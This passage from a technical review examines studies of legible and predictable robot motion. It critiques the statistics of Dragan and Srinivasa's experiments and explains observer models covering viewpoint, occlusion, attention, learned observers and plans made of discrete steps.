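The result for the human is unclear. Dragan and Srinivasa count it as support for their hypothesis, but they report a p-value of 0.28, which would mean no reliable difference. Dragan repeats the value in her thesis the following year. A missing zero would explain the conflict, since 0.028 would be significant, but the text gives no test statistic for this comparison that could confirm it.

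The study's other figures do not settle the matter either. If the groups were equal in size, a p-value near 0.28 would correspond to a gap of about 0.6 points between the human's two reaches, and a p-value near 0.028 to a gap of about 0.9 points. Both gaps are compatible with the printed F-values. In either case, the gap is about 1.7 or 1.8 points for the dot and roughly zero for HERB. The claim about the human is therefore inconsistent as printed, and only the result for the dot gives unambiguous support.

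### Why HERB was different

The drawings show what went wrong with HERB. People expected the dot and the human to move in a straight line, but they were split on HERB, with some expecting a straight line and others a curve more like the legible reach.

To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people without a technical background how they thought HERB would reach for the object. Each of the five imagined a different motion and gave a different reason for it:

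- One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, so it would come in from the right.
- Another also expected it to come in from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a person.
- A third thought HERB was too stiff to reach as a human does. She expected it to move one joint at a time, along two straight segments that met at a point on the right.
- A fourth expected a grasp from above, which would suit HERB's hand better.
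- The fifth thought HERB would push against the other object and use it as a prop.

Many of the original participants had also drawn paths made of straight segments, as in the third answer. Several of these people were reasoning about efficiency or safety, as observers do according to the principle of rational action, but they had different ideas about HERB's body and what it could do.

Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that people had a different cost function in mind from the one they had assumed, and that a predictable robot would have to adapt to the particular person watching it. This is a fair reading. The score failed because it used the wrong cost function, C. The definition of predictable motion still holds, since it refers to what the observer expects and not to straight lines.

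But if a wrong C can explain any mismatch after the fact, the predictability score is of little use for predicting how people will see a new robot until somebody has measured their expectations separately. Five interviews are far too few to show how common each expectation is, though they do make it doubtful that one cost function could fit everyone.

The HERB result also bears on the paper's main claim, that legibility and predictability can conflict. HERB's bowed reach made the goal clear sooner than the direct one and matched expectations at least as well, so the more legible motion was no less predictable. The study therefore showed the conflict for a dot, and perhaps for a human, but not for HERB, the only physical robot it included.

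### When people knew the goal

In the legibility half, Dragan and Srinivasa combined speed and correctness into one number. A wrong answer scored zero, and a correct answer scored more the earlier it came. The legible reaches averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73 (F(1, 241) = 5.62, p = .019). Stopping the video at a random moment and guessing would average 2.5, so people were clearly using what they saw.

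The effect size was again η² = .02, and this time it agrees with the F-value. The random baseline of 2.5 implies a scale from 0 to 10, because half of all random guesses would be right and they would come, on average, halfway through the video. If everybody had answered correctly, a difference of one point would equal a tenth of the video. In a reach that takes two seconds at normal speed, that is a fifth of a second, which is about a person's reaction time. Part of the difference may have come from more correct answers rather than faster ones.

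Giving every wrong answer a zero is harsh, because it treats a person who guessed wrong early as someone who would never have changed her mind. To allow for this, Dragan and Srinivasa also estimated the probability of a correct guess at each moment. They assumed that everyone begins at 50% and is certain at the end, and joined each person's answer to those two points with straight lines. By this estimate, a correct guess was more likely with the legible reach throughout the motion. But the lines between the points are assumptions, since each person answered only once.

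The legible reach's advantage looked strong for the dot and HERB and weaker for the human, but the analysis found no significant difference between characters in how much it helped, so the pattern may be noise. People who watched the human were usually right but answered late. Dragan and Srinivasa plausibly suggest that people know human motion so well that even a slightly odd reach makes them hesitate, so a human would have to exaggerate less.

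Encouragingly, HERB's legible reach worked even though the assumed cost function did not match what people expected of HERB. To score well on legibility, a motion only has to fit the true goal better than the rival goal. A swing to the right fits the right-hand object better under many ideas of what is efficient for a robot, including most of those the five interviewees described. Predictability is stricter, because the robot has to match the motion the person imagined.

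These findings rest on one pair of reaches per character, chosen because the formulas disagreed about them. They show that such pairs exist, but not that people's judgements follow the scores more generally, for instance that a reach with a legibility score of 0.80 is easier to read than one with 0.75. Wallkotter and colleagues make a related criticism of the whole field, that researchers usually compare their own method's best trajectory with one alternative between two fixed points and then conclude that their method is better. But people use motion planners because they don't know in advance where the robot will have to move, and a method that does better between two points may do worse elsewhere in the workspace.

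### More and more exaggeration

The second study, in *Generating Legible Motion*, is a stronger test because it varied the amount of exaggeration in steps and used a planner to produce the motions. Dragan and Srinivasa used only the dot, again with two possible goals. They set β, the upper limit on a trajectory's cost, to 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, and had the planner find the most legible trajectory within each limit. They also included the predictable trajectory, which had no exaggeration.

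The researchers expected people to recognise the goal sooner as β rose, up to a point, beyond which the motion would become too strange and recognition would take longer. They recruited 320 people on Mechanical Turk and kept 297 responses after removing incomplete ones and those with a wrong answer to the control question. Each person watched a video of one trajectory, slowed down to 28 seconds, and stopped it when confident of the goal. The scoring rule was the same as before.

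The size of the trust region, β, had a clear effect on legibility (F(6, 290) = 12.57, p < .001), and this effect (η² = .2) was far larger than either effect in the first study. Every trajectory with β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one, and average legibility was highest at β = 40.

The first part of the hypothesis held. People read the planner's exaggerated motion sooner than the straight path, and 20 was enough for a reliable gain. The order among the exaggerated trajectories is less certain. Those at 20, 40, 80 and 320 were all significantly more legible than the one at 10, but Dragan and Srinivasa list no such result for 160, even though it lies between 80 and 320. With around 42 people per trajectory, the average at 40 may be the highest partly by luck.

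The second part of the hypothesis did not hold. Beyond 40 the average stopped rising, but it did not fall significantly, even at 320. Dragan and Srinivasa report that the difference between 40 and 320 was significantly less than 2.81 points (t(84) = 1.67, p = .05). That t-value is almost exactly at the boundary of significance, so 2.81 is the largest fall that the data could not quite rule out. The results chart plots average scores on an axis from 15 to 27, which suggests that the score is the number of seconds left in the video. If so, the data exclude a loss of more than about three seconds out of 28, but a smaller loss is quite possible.

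The model's own legibility score gains less and less from each increase in exaggeration, as the made-up bottle example showed, so people's scores would level off at high β even if they behaved exactly like the modelled observer. A levelling-off therefore doesn't by itself show that the observer model fails. Evidence for a trust region has to come from people doing something the model doesn't predict, such as losing confidence or giving up on both goals.

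### What the average missed

The timing of the answers at high values of β was slight evidence of this. Most came near the beginning of the video and the rest near the end. A person who answers in the first few seconds never sees the strange part of the motion, so the stop-the-video method cannot record how she would have interpreted it.

Dragan and Srinivasa therefore ran a follow-up with 90 people in which they questioned everyone at the same point, after showing them only the first half of the motion. The motion followed either the predictable trajectory or one with β set to 40 or 320. Participants predicted the goal, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and rated how strongly they believed the dot was heading for neither goal. The analysis of confidence penalised wrong predictions, with a larger penalty when the person was more confident.

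Confidence was highest at 40, and the differences among the three groups were significant (F(2, 84) = 3.64, p = .03). The most important comparison is between 40 and 320. The text calls this difference significant but gives another odd number, p = 0.45, with t(57) = 2.43. The conference paper, the journal article and the thesis all print the same p-value.

The printed p-value of 0.45 is inconsistent with the t-value. A t of 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .02, or about .045 after the usual Tukey correction for comparing three groups. Most likely, a zero was left out of .045, in which case the drop in confidence is only just significant.

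People's belief that the dot was heading for neither goal gives much stronger evidence. This belief was significantly lower at 40 than at 320 (t(57) = 5.7, p < .001). If the two groups were about equal in size, the difference was roughly one and a half standard deviations, which is very large. People who watched the most exaggerated motion did start to consider explanations outside the observer model's closed list of goals.

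One weakness of the follow-up is that its question suggested the idea of a third destination. Viewers who would never have thought of one may agree, when asked, that there could be one. But everyone answered the same question, so this cannot easily explain why the groups differed so much.

Most people still guessed the right goal despite the extra doubt. The chart of success rates runs only from 80% to 100%, so at least four out of five people in each group picked the right goal from the first half of the motion. Dragan and Srinivasa write that observers of overly unpredictable motion "can no longer accurately and confidently predict the goal", which overstates the loss of accuracy. The main change was that people trusted their answers less. That could still be a serious problem for someone clearing a table with a robot, since she may wait when she could safely act.

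The same chart shows that most people knew the goal by halfway even when the dot took the straight path, so any benefit from legible motion in this scene comes mostly in the first half.

The follow-up also compared β values of 40 and 320 but skipped 80 and 160, so the edge of the trust region, where people's trust in the motion begins to fail, might lie anywhere between 40 and 320. A designer could not apply the value 40 to a robot arm anyway, because β depends on the units and the length of the reach. The study gives stronger evidence that some limit exists, for a dot with two goals, than it gives for any particular value.

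### How to question a viewer

Part of the difficulty in these studies comes from their measures. The time at which a person stops the video records when she made up her mind, which is close to the definition of legibility, but it also depends on how cautious she is. Two people who are both 80% sure may stop at different times, because one is happy to guess and the other wants to be certain. In an online study, a wrong or late answer has no consequences for either of them. With a robot across the table it would, and experiments in which people act alongside the robot can measure those consequences.

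When the experimenter chooses when to ask the question, the viewer's caution doesn't affect the timing, but each answer covers only one point in the motion. Wallkotter and colleagues address this by showing each participant one reach stopped at four points, from the shortest part to the full motion. They add that this method is easier to use online than a stop button, but that a stop button suits physical robots because they already have an emergency stop.

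In their results, the share of correct answers for one of the reaches towards the blue object dipped at the halfway point before it recovered. A stop button can miss this kind of unclear middle. Another reach, which they had designed to be confusing, made people guess the wrong object at first.

In this method each person answers four times, so earlier answers may affect later ones. Someone who picked the blue object after a quarter of the reach may stick with it out of consistency, or may change her mind only because being asked again makes her doubt her first answer. Showing each part to a different group would avoid this but would need four times as many people. The share of correct answers also doesn't distinguish people who knew the goal from people who guessed correctly, so a confidence rating like the one in the 2013 follow-up is a useful addition.

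The 1-to-7 predictability rating depends on how people use the scale, and because each participant saw both reaches, the first may have influenced the rating of the second. The drawings avoid the scale. In principle, one could measure the distance between the path a person drew before the video and the path they drew after it, which is closer to the definition than a rating is. Dragan and Srinivasa collected both drawings but report them only as pictures, without a numerical comparison. A drawing also leaves out speed, so it would not show that someone had expected the hand to slow down near the bottle.

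Recent studies still question passive viewers in much the same way. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) compares ways for a robot to signal what it will do in spaces it shares with people. Each participant watched ten clips of a moving robot, drawn from a set of 78 and lasting just under ten seconds on average. After each clip, they predicted what the robot would do next and rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were and how much they would trust the robot to move safely around people.

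Viewers predicted the robot's next move, such as turning left, stopping or letting a pedestrian go first, rather than its final destination. This suits a robot in a corridor better than asking about its goal. The answers also included "Other", so viewers could say if they thought the robot was doing something else. In 2013, Dragan and Srinivasa had needed a second experiment to find out whether viewers thought this.

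## What the observer expects, sees and attends to

The basic observer model assumes that a person judges efficiency by the same measure as the robot, sees the whole motion in three dimensions and watches it closely. The first assumption did not hold for viewers of HERB. A person at a real table may also sit to one side, have a cereal box partly blocking her view or be checking her phone, and each of these changes a different part of the formula.

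### Learning the cost function from demonstrations

One way to find out how someone expects a robot to move is to have her guide its arm through a few reaches. In her thesis, Dragan describes two ways to use such demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a cost function from them. It assumes that C is a weighted sum of measurable features:

C(ξ) = w₁f₁(ξ) + w₂f₂(ξ) + …

The features might be the length of the path, its closeness to obstacles and how far the wrist turns. The robot then looks for the weights that make the demonstrated trajectory ξ_D most probable under the exponential rule of the observer model:

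P(ξ_D | S, G, w) = exp(−C(ξ_D)) / Z

Z is the total of exp(−C) over all trajectories from S to G. If the person hardly turns her wrist in any of her demonstrations, wrist movement gets a high weight, and the robot can use that weight for reaches she never demonstrated.

The difficulty is Z, which changes with every change of the weights. For an arm with seven joints, the robot cannot compute it. Dragan therefore keeps the demonstration itself and adapts it. When the bottle has moved, the robot looks for the trajectory that ends at the new place and differs least from the demonstrated one:

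minimise ‖ξ_D − ξ‖²_M, where ξ has the new start and the new goal

The norm M defines what counts as a small difference. If M measures differences in velocity and the bottle moves 10 centimetres to the right, the halfway point of the reach moves 5 centimetres. Dragan proves that dynamic movement primitives, a popular way of replaying demonstrations, do this calculation with one fixed M. A robot can also learn M from examples of how a person would adapt a reach. In her tests, a learned M was better than the fixed one at reproducing demonstrations that the robot had not trained on.

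Adapting demonstrations produces a reach that the person is likely to expect, but no cost-to-go for the other bottles. Without those costs, the robot cannot compute her goal posterior, the probability she assigns to each bottle being the target. Legible motion therefore still requires the cost function, which is hard to learn.

### Accustoming people to the robot

Novices also find it hard to give a robot good demonstrations, so *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) tested whether people could instead learn the robot's cost function by watching it move.

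Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 25 people online and showed them videos of HERB reaching for a bottle. The bottle could stand at 15 places on a grid with 15-centimetre spacing, and the videos showed reaches to 13 of them. Before and after this training, participants took a test with six situations. In each, they imagined how HERB would reach, watched three different reaches and chose the one that matched what they had imagined, or none. Two situations came from the training set, two changed the arm's starting position or added an obstacle, and two used the places left out of the training.

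People chose HERB's actual motion from three videos 62% of the time before training and 77% afterwards (p = .0035), where random choice would give 33%. Even in situations that had appeared in the training, they were right only 84% of the time, and they did not improve for the two unseen places. This is a modest result, given that people had a single task and were trying to learn it.

A second group watched HERB move under a different cost function, which penalized wrist movement more than shoulder movement, the opposite of how people reach. Their accuracy rose from 34% to 48%. When the more natural reach was among the options, 48% still chose it after training, and 43% chose the motion they had just studied. A group that watched 21 reaches instead of 13 did no better, and a group that watched 29 did somewhat worse.

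The test may even overstate the benefit of the training. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that taking the test before the training could have shown people what to look for during it. They could have measured this effect with a comparison group that took the test twice without training, but they did not have one.

People were also willing to stand closer to the robot once they knew how it moves. Dragan and Srinivasa asked 16 people to stand as close to the real HERB as they could while still confident that its arm would miss them. After watching the videos, they stood 19 centimetres closer on average. The new average was near the true safe distance, but half of them now stood closer than that. People who are sometimes surprised by a robot's motion may keep a safer distance than people who think they can predict it.

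### Can legible motion become predictable?

If people can learn a robot's habits, they might come to expect its exaggerated reaches too. In the first made-up example, a reach that bowed to the right had a probability of 0.09 if the robot was reaching for the right bottle and 0.01 if it was reaching for the left. Suppose the observer has seen the robot bow outwards so often that the first probability has risen to 0.69 while the second has stayed the same. She now expects the bowed reach when the robot is reaching for the right bottle, and seeing it makes her almost 99% sure that the right bottle is the goal. Predictability and legibility would then no longer conflict, even though the robot's motion hadn't changed.

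Dragan and Srinivasa did not test this, because neither of their two kinds of motion was optimised for legibility. Their results suggest that it would work only in part. An exaggerated reach to the same bottle curves right or left depending on where the other bottles are, so the observer would have to learn a rule about the whole scene rather than a single shape. People in the study had trouble even with new positions of one bottle. But the rule "it swings away from the things it isn't reaching for" is easy to put into words, unlike a preference for moving the shoulder. It would probably work best at a workstation where the same few bins always stand in the same places.

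A robot can also help by repeating its movements. In his master's thesis, *Toward Enabling Safe & Efficient Human-Robot Manipulation in Shared Workspaces*, Hayne (2016) gave a planner one objective that draws the arm towards space it has used before and another that keeps it out of space the person uses. Eleven people each did 20 runs of a task beside the robot. They succeeded most often when the planner used both objectives, and least often when the robot repeated its movements perfectly but took no account of where they moved.

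### Where the observer is standing

The basic model gives the observer the robot's exact configuration. A real observer has a flat view from one side, in which some movements hardly show. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, therefore project the trajectory and the goals onto her view plane, as a camera would. If T(ξ) is the projected trajectory, the new cost is

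C̄(ξ) = C(T(ξ))

The rest of the model stays the same. The observer now expects the robot to move efficiently in the picture she sees, so a straight line in that picture is the most predictable motion.

The bottle example shows how much the observer's viewpoint can matter. Suppose she sits to the robot's left and looks across the table from 9 degrees above it. The right bottle is 20 centimetres further from her than the left one but, ignoring perspective, appears only 3 centimetres higher in her view. Halfway through the bulging reach, when the hand is 15 centimetres to the right, she is 95% sure of the right bottle under the basic model. With the projected cost, she is only 52% sure, because the hand has moved almost directly away from her. If the hand rises 15 centimetres instead, she is 61% sure, because rising looks like moving towards the further bottle.

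The planner of Nikolaidis and colleagues finds the same solution. For an observer at the side, it exaggerates upwards instead of to the right, which is equally efficient in the real world. In an online study with 196 participants, a dot moving along this kind of path was more legible from the side than one on the usual path (p = .04), but only by about 0.3 standard deviations. Scores fell for both paths late in the video, when the dot came down towards its goal. Several people wrote that it seemed to be changing goals. The rise had suggested the further goal, so the descent looked like a move towards the nearer one. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest moving above the goal first and then straight down.

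The gain was larger for a simulated seven-joint arm, which people watched from the side or from a three-quarter view. They named the right goal 20% of the time with the usual legible motion and 44% of the time with motion planned for their viewpoint. But 44% is still poor. With two bottles in the scene, as in the paper's illustrations, random guessing would do better, and the usual legible motion would have led most people to the wrong bottle. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that changing the arm's path may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest using the robot's head and torso as well.

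People watching a video have fewer clues to depth than people in a room, who can judge it by using both eyes and moving their heads. The study therefore probably exaggerates how badly ordinary legible motion works from the side. The projection also reintroduces the problem of units, because distances in a picture depend on its scale. A designer would have to refit λ, the strictness of the observer's expectation, for each viewpoint.

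### When something blocks the view

Nikolaidis and colleagues also model an observer who loses sight of the robot behind an object. Before that happens, her posterior is the usual one. While the robot is hidden, she does not know its configuration Q, so the model averages over the places x where it could be by now:

P(G | what she has seen) ∝ exp(V_G(S)) × [average of exp(−V_G(x)) over the possible places x] × P(G)

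Once the robot reappears, the path it took while hidden doesn't affect the observer's inference about its goal. She has to sum over every path it could have taken, and that sum is the same for all goals, so it cancels, just as the snippet's cost does in the basic model.

The observer learns nothing from movements she can't see, so the gradient of the legibility score is zero while the robot is hidden. If a planner can make the path less efficient only by a fixed amount, it will add detours where the robot is visible and let it go more or less straight while it is out of sight.

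In the test, a dot passed behind a grey area with a small window in it. The usual legible path missed the window, while the path planned to account for the grey area went through it. Ninety-four people watched one path or the other and guessed the goal after 6, 12 and 18 seconds of a 22-second video. The path through the window was more legible overall (p = .01), and nearly all the difference came at 12 seconds. At 18 seconds, when the dot was in view again, the two groups gave almost the same answers. This fits the claim that the hidden path does not matter, though by then the dot was so close to its goal that most people might have guessed correctly after either path.

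One detail of the model is doubtful. In an example by Nikolaidis and colleagues, the observer's confidence in the right goal keeps rising while she cannot see the robot, because she imagines it getting closer and closer to that goal. But what she imagines is not evidence, and during that time she learns only that the robot has not come out yet. Under Bayes' rule, her confidence should change only to the extent that this is more likely for one goal than for another.

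### Observers with a limited field of view

A robot that crosses a room may spend most of its journey outside a person's field of view. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022), in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, study a robot waiter and diners who look in different directions. They give each point of the path a visibility between 0 and 1:

visibility = max(1 − θ / 60°, 0)

Here θ is the angle between the diner's gaze and the robot, for a field of view 120 degrees wide. The robot has a visibility of 1 straight ahead of her, 0.5 at 30 degrees and 0 from 60 degrees outwards. Visibility replaces the weight on early moments in the legibility score, which becomes

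legibility for this observer = (1/T) ∫ P(G\* | current position) × visibility dt

The score divides by the whole duration T, so time out of view counts as zero. An early signal that the diner cannot see no longer raises the score.

Taylor and colleagues also define the posterior using the start and the current position but not the path between them, since a diner may have missed most of that path. Leaving out the path has no effect, because its cost already cancels out of the basic formula.

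In a test of the score, 300 people watched videos of a simulated restaurant from five seats round one table. The robot was going either to that table or to another. For each table, it had a separate path tailored to each seat and one path that ignored the viewer's field of view. While a video played, participants moved a slider to show which table they thought the robot was approaching. From the worst seat, the robot was visible for 43% of the tailored path to the viewer's own table, compared with 25% of the path that ignored the field of view.

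Tailored paths helped viewers with poor seats judge more accurately on average and lengthened the last unbroken stretch in which they identified the right table. Viewers who could already see the whole path to their table did not benefit. The tailored paths to that table also produced more moments of renewed doubt, which rose from 0.34 to 0.59 per video for the worst seat and from 0.38 to 0.81 for the next worst.

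Taylor and colleagues trace the doubt to a sharp turn in the tailored path. In the model, the robot's own table was the more likely goal throughout, because the robot was always nearer to it, but viewers thought the robot was about to pass them. When asked how they had decided, 158 participants mentioned the direction of movement and 63 mentioned how far the robot was from the tables. The basic model ignores direction, which made its prediction wrong here. Another 92 participants relied on the robot's eyes or where it seemed to be looking, which the model also leaves out.

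### Why one path may not serve everyone

A path that suits one observer can be worse for the person beside her. When the robot was heading to the other table, viewers often did worse with a path tailored to another seat than with one tailored to their own. Their distance from that seat did not fully determine how well they did. Of two neighbours equally far from the intended viewer, the one on the right consistently did better, probably because more of the robot's approach was visible from there.

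The bottles show the same conflict between viewpoints. An observer across the table needs the hand to swing sideways, and one sitting beside the robot needs it to rise. With at most 2.67 units of extra cost, the hand's path can bulge 10 centimetres sideways or 10 centimetres upwards. If it bulges both ways, it can do so by only 7 centimetres in each direction, so each observer gets a weaker signal than if the motion were planned for her alone.

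When several people are watching, the planner needs a rule for combining their scores. Suppose one path scores 0.90 for a diner with a good view and 0.30 for one with a poor view, and another path scores 0.55 and 0.50. Adding the scores favours the first path, while comparing the lower score on each path favours the second. Taylor and colleagues point out that adding can neglect people with poor views, but that giving those people too much weight makes the motion worse for everyone else. A robot waiter might reasonably give priority to the table it is about to serve.

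*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* adds up the scores and lets the designer give each observer a weight M_o:

total score = Σ M_o × [legibility of the part of ξ that observer o can see]

Each legibility score covers only the time that the observer can see the robot, so a short, clear glimpse can score as well as a long view. The restaurant score, by contrast, is higher when the robot stays in sight longer.

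In an example with three possible goals and one cooperative observer who can see only part of the area, the path optimised for an observer who sees everything scores 0.333, the same as if she stayed undecided between the goals. This path curves away from the other goals and so out of her view. A straight path scores 0.440 because it happens to cross the region she can see. The path planned for her limited view scores 0.452, only slightly more, because staying in view means heading partly towards the wrong goals. Exaggerating a motion where the observer can't see it can therefore be worse than not exaggerating it at all.

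These results come from simulation, and none of the examples has two cooperative observers who need different motions. The planner also sets an observer's probability for the true goal to zero when she sees nothing. She would actually keep her initial probability, which is one third for three equally likely goals, so the planner overstates what the robot gains by entering her view.

### How much attention the observer pays

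A person can have the robot in full view and still take in little of what it does. Goyal and colleagues represent a distracted pedestrian by dividing every cost by a parameter λ:

P(G\* | motion) = exp(−C(motion, G\*) / λ) / Σ exp(−C(motion, G) / λ)

C(motion, G) is the cost of reaching G by way of the motion so far, and the sum is over all candidate goals. This λ is the reciprocal of the λ in exp(−λC), so a larger value means the observer is less certain.

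In an earlier example, a path that includes the snippet has a total cost of 11 if it ends at the right bottle and 13 if it ends at the left one. The table shows how observers with different levels of attention interpret that difference.

| λ | Right bottle | Left bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 62% | 38% |
| Extremely large | 50% | 50% |

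The top and bottom rows show the two limits. As λ approaches zero, the observer becomes certain of the goal with the lowest cost, even if the next lowest is only slightly higher. As λ grows without limit, the costs stop mattering, and each of the n candidate goals gets a probability of 1/n.

A less attentive observer needs a stronger signal. In the scored bottle example, an observer with λ = 1 is 88% sure a quarter of a second into a reach that bulges by 10 centimetres. For an observer with λ = 2 to be as sure at that moment, the reach has to bulge by 23 centimetres, which raises the extra cost of the detour more than fivefold, from 2.7 to 14.5. Goyal and colleagues expect vivid signals to help distracted pedestrians, but in this model such signals are also the least efficient.

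The formula has no prior probabilities, so a fully distracted observer thinks all goals are equally likely. This is implausible for someone who has watched the robot fetch the same bottle every morning. If the prior P(G) multiplies each term, she falls back on what she already expects, which seems closer to what distraction does. A single λ also treats her as equally inattentive throughout the motion. Someone reading a message more often misses the first half completely and then looks up. Visibility weights, like those for the diners, would describe her better if they treated the robot as hidden while she looks at her phone.

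### Learning the observer from people's guesses

A designer could train a model on what people actually guess, instead of correcting the assumed observer one input at a time. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) proposes a way to do this with the data that researchers already collect when they test a planner. If 70 of 100 viewers think that a motion is heading for the right bottle, the model should learn to give that bottle a probability of 0.7.

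SLOT-V uses a small neural network, V, that takes a point on the path, measured relative to a goal, and returns a number for how strongly passing through that point suggests the goal. The system adds up these numbers along the trajectory and turns the totals into probabilities:

score(G) = ∫ V(ξ(t) − G) dt

P(G | ξ) = exp(score(G)) / Σ exp(score of each candidate goal)

Because V considers one goal at a time, the trained model also works in scenes with a different number of objects. A robot that learns its movements directly from people's feedback usually has to train again when the scene changes.

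Wallkötter and colleagues trained SLOT-V using 100,000 random trajectories of a simulated arm above a table with cubes, with labels from four existing formulas. They have not yet trained it on labels from people. On new arrangements of cubes, SLOT-V was 90% accurate at reproducing Dragan and Srinivasa's formula and 88% accurate for the version with a viewpoint. A competing method, adapted from research on learning rewards, reached 78% and 84%. These figures show that the network is flexible enough to imitate existing observer models, including any flaws in them.

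SLOT-V needed about 10,000 trajectories to reach 80% accuracy. If people labelled them, each trajectory would need several viewers for the share of guesses to be meaningful, and ten viewers each would mean 100,000 guesses. Wallkötter and colleagues accept that this is too many and suggest choosing the trajectories more cleverly. They also suggest learning only the unknown settings of an ordinary formula, which seems more practical because a handful of guesses might be enough to fit λ.

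More data would not fix every fault. The score is a sum over points, so it stays the same if the robot visits those points in a different order. The restaurant viewers judged the robot largely by its direction, which a network cannot learn to do if it receives only positions.

### Cluttered scenes

Most of these tests had two or three possible goals. On a crowded table, a hand that swings away from one object moves towards another, and the observer may not have noticed all the possible goals. *SLOT-V* includes scenes with up to eight cubes, but its labels come from formulas, so it provides little evidence of what people would guess in those scenes.

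*Through the Clutter* (2024) tests people in such a scene. Its planner uses a potential field, in which the target attracts the hand and the other objects repel it, so the hand avoids heading for objects it will not pick up. In clutter, this planner's motion was significantly more legible than that of an established legible planner, but participants could not reliably guess the target with either one. The paper raises the concern that people who cannot tell what a robot is reaching for will trust it less and be less comfortable working with it, especially where the clutter is worse or a mistake matters more.

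## Definitions for plans made of discrete steps

When a robot clears a table, a person helping it knows that everything has to go, but not whether the robot will take the mug or the glasses next. The robot therefore has more to convey than the goal of a single reach. Planners treat such a job as a series of separate actions, such as "pick up the mug". The trajectory becomes a sequence of states and actions, and the snippet becomes the first few entries in that sequence.

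Actions can also fail. If a glass slips out of the hand one time in ten, the robot cannot plan the whole sequence in advance. It needs a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state it might reach. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each outcome of an action, and a reward for each step. The value of a policy is the average total reward from a given state onwards. If the rewards are negative costs, the cost-to-go is the negative of the best policy's value. For a grasp that costs 1 per attempt and fails one time in ten, the cost-to-go is 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

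The observer model changes too. Planning researchers often use the version by Baker and colleagues, which assigns a probability to each action a in each state s:

π(a | s, G) ∝ exp(λ Q_G(s, a))

Q_G(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then pursuing G as well as possible, and λ again expresses how strictly the observer expects the robot to be efficient. She infers the goal by multiplying these probabilities over the actions she has seen. If a glass slips, she learns nothing about the goal from the slip, because it is equally likely whatever the goal is.

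### Foreseeing the rest of a plan

Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, consider an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions of a plan. The plan's t-predictability is the probability that she correctly infers all the remaining actions:

P(remaining actions | S, G, first t actions)

They calculate it with the exponential rule for whole plans. The cost of the first t actions cancels, which leaves

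t-predictability = exp(−cost of the remaining actions) / [total of exp(−cost) over all ways of finishing]

When t is 0, the observer has seen nothing, and the plan with the lowest cost is the most predictable one, as in the 2013 definition. For larger t this is no longer true. Suppose a hand has to collect a mug 20 centimetres to its left and two glasses, 10 centimetres apart, about 30 centimetres to its right. The cost is the length of the path in units of 10 centimetres. Each row of the table covers two orders that differ only in which glass comes first.

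| Order | Length | Probability before the hand moves | Probability after the first item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, glass, other glass | 8.0 | 37% | 50% |
| Glass, other glass, mug | 9.1 | 13% | 98% |
| Glass, mug, other glass | 13.1 | 0.2% | 2% |

The shortest plan begins with the mug, but then the observer can only guess which glass comes next. If the robot starts with a glass, its path is 13% longer, and she can be almost certain of the rest. A planner that maximises 1-predictability therefore starts with a glass, despite the longer path.

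A t-predictable robot can choose an ending that is easy to foresee, which a legible robot cannot do because the goal it conveys is fixed. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a household robot that picks up a knife. If it acts legibly, a person can infer that it is going to slice vegetables, and if it acts t-predictably, she can also infer the order in which it will cut them.

The cost of the first t actions cancels out, so the score does not limit how wasteful they can be. As with legibility, the planner needs a penalty or a limit on total cost.

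The denominator is hard to compute because the number of ways to finish grows very fast. With ten items, 362,880 orders remain after the first item. Fisac and colleagues therefore add up only the terms for the most efficient orders. This shortcut gave the same 1-predictable plan as the full calculation in 242 of 270 random layouts. In the others, its plan averaged 99% of the best possible score.

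They also derive a version for continuous motion. The robot should move to a configuration from which the best path to the goal is much better than similar paths, so it would take the narrower of two passages. This corresponds to the width of the bowl around the best trajectory in the earlier derivation of the goal posterior. Dragan eliminated that width by assuming a quadratic cost. Under the squared-speed cost, the bowl has the same width for every configuration at a given time, so the robot gains nothing by choosing one over another.

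### Two studies of t-predictable plans

In an online experiment, Fisac and colleagues showed 200 people robots that had to visit five or six targets. The robot paused after zero, one or two targets, and participants clicked on the remaining ones in the order they expected the robot to visit them. Each person saw three robots, whose planners maximised 0-, 1- and 2-predictability.

People predicted best when the planner's t matched the number of targets they had seen, though after two targets the 2-predictable robot's lead over the 1-predictable one was not significant. Across layouts and conditions, the model's probability of a correct prediction correlated at 0.87 with the share of people who got the order right. This correlation supports an observer model much more strongly than the first studies of reaching did, because it covers a range of scores. But the correlation would be just as high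 if the model's probabilities were all too large by the same factor. Fisac and colleagues also kept only the 15 layouts with the largest predicted gains, so the benefit in an average layout is probably smaller.

People's preferences did not always match how well they predicted the robot's actions. Those who saw two targets did not prefer the 2-predictable robot to the 1-predictable one, and some complained about the 2-predictable robot's strange starting points. One person who saw fewer than two targets wrote that it "almost seemed like it was trying to trip me up on purpose". A robot that optimises to be predictable after two steps can annoy an observer during those steps. Fisac and colleagues suggest maximising a weighted mixture of t-predictability scores for several values of t.

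Fourteen people then took part in a study with physical robots. An autonomous robot drove to five power sources marked on the floor. The participant had to work out the order in time to steer a small remote-controlled robot to the third, fourth and fifth sources and jam their sensors before the autonomous robot reached them. People completed more trials with the 1-predictable robot than with the one that took the shortest path (p < .001), and 12 of the 14 preferred it. The sample is small, but favourable layouts are unlikely to explain the result, because the four layouts included some in which online participants had predicted the shortest path better.

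### Rewards that depend on a belief

t-predictability assumes that the robot can carry out the plan it has chosen. For robots whose actions may fail, Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, define the observer-aware Markov decision process. They keep the states, actions and outcome probabilities of an ordinary MDP and add a set of types, such as the goals the robot might have. A belief function B takes everything that has happened so far and returns the probability that the observer gives each type. The reward can then depend on that belief as well as on the state and the action.

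Different rewards produce different properties:

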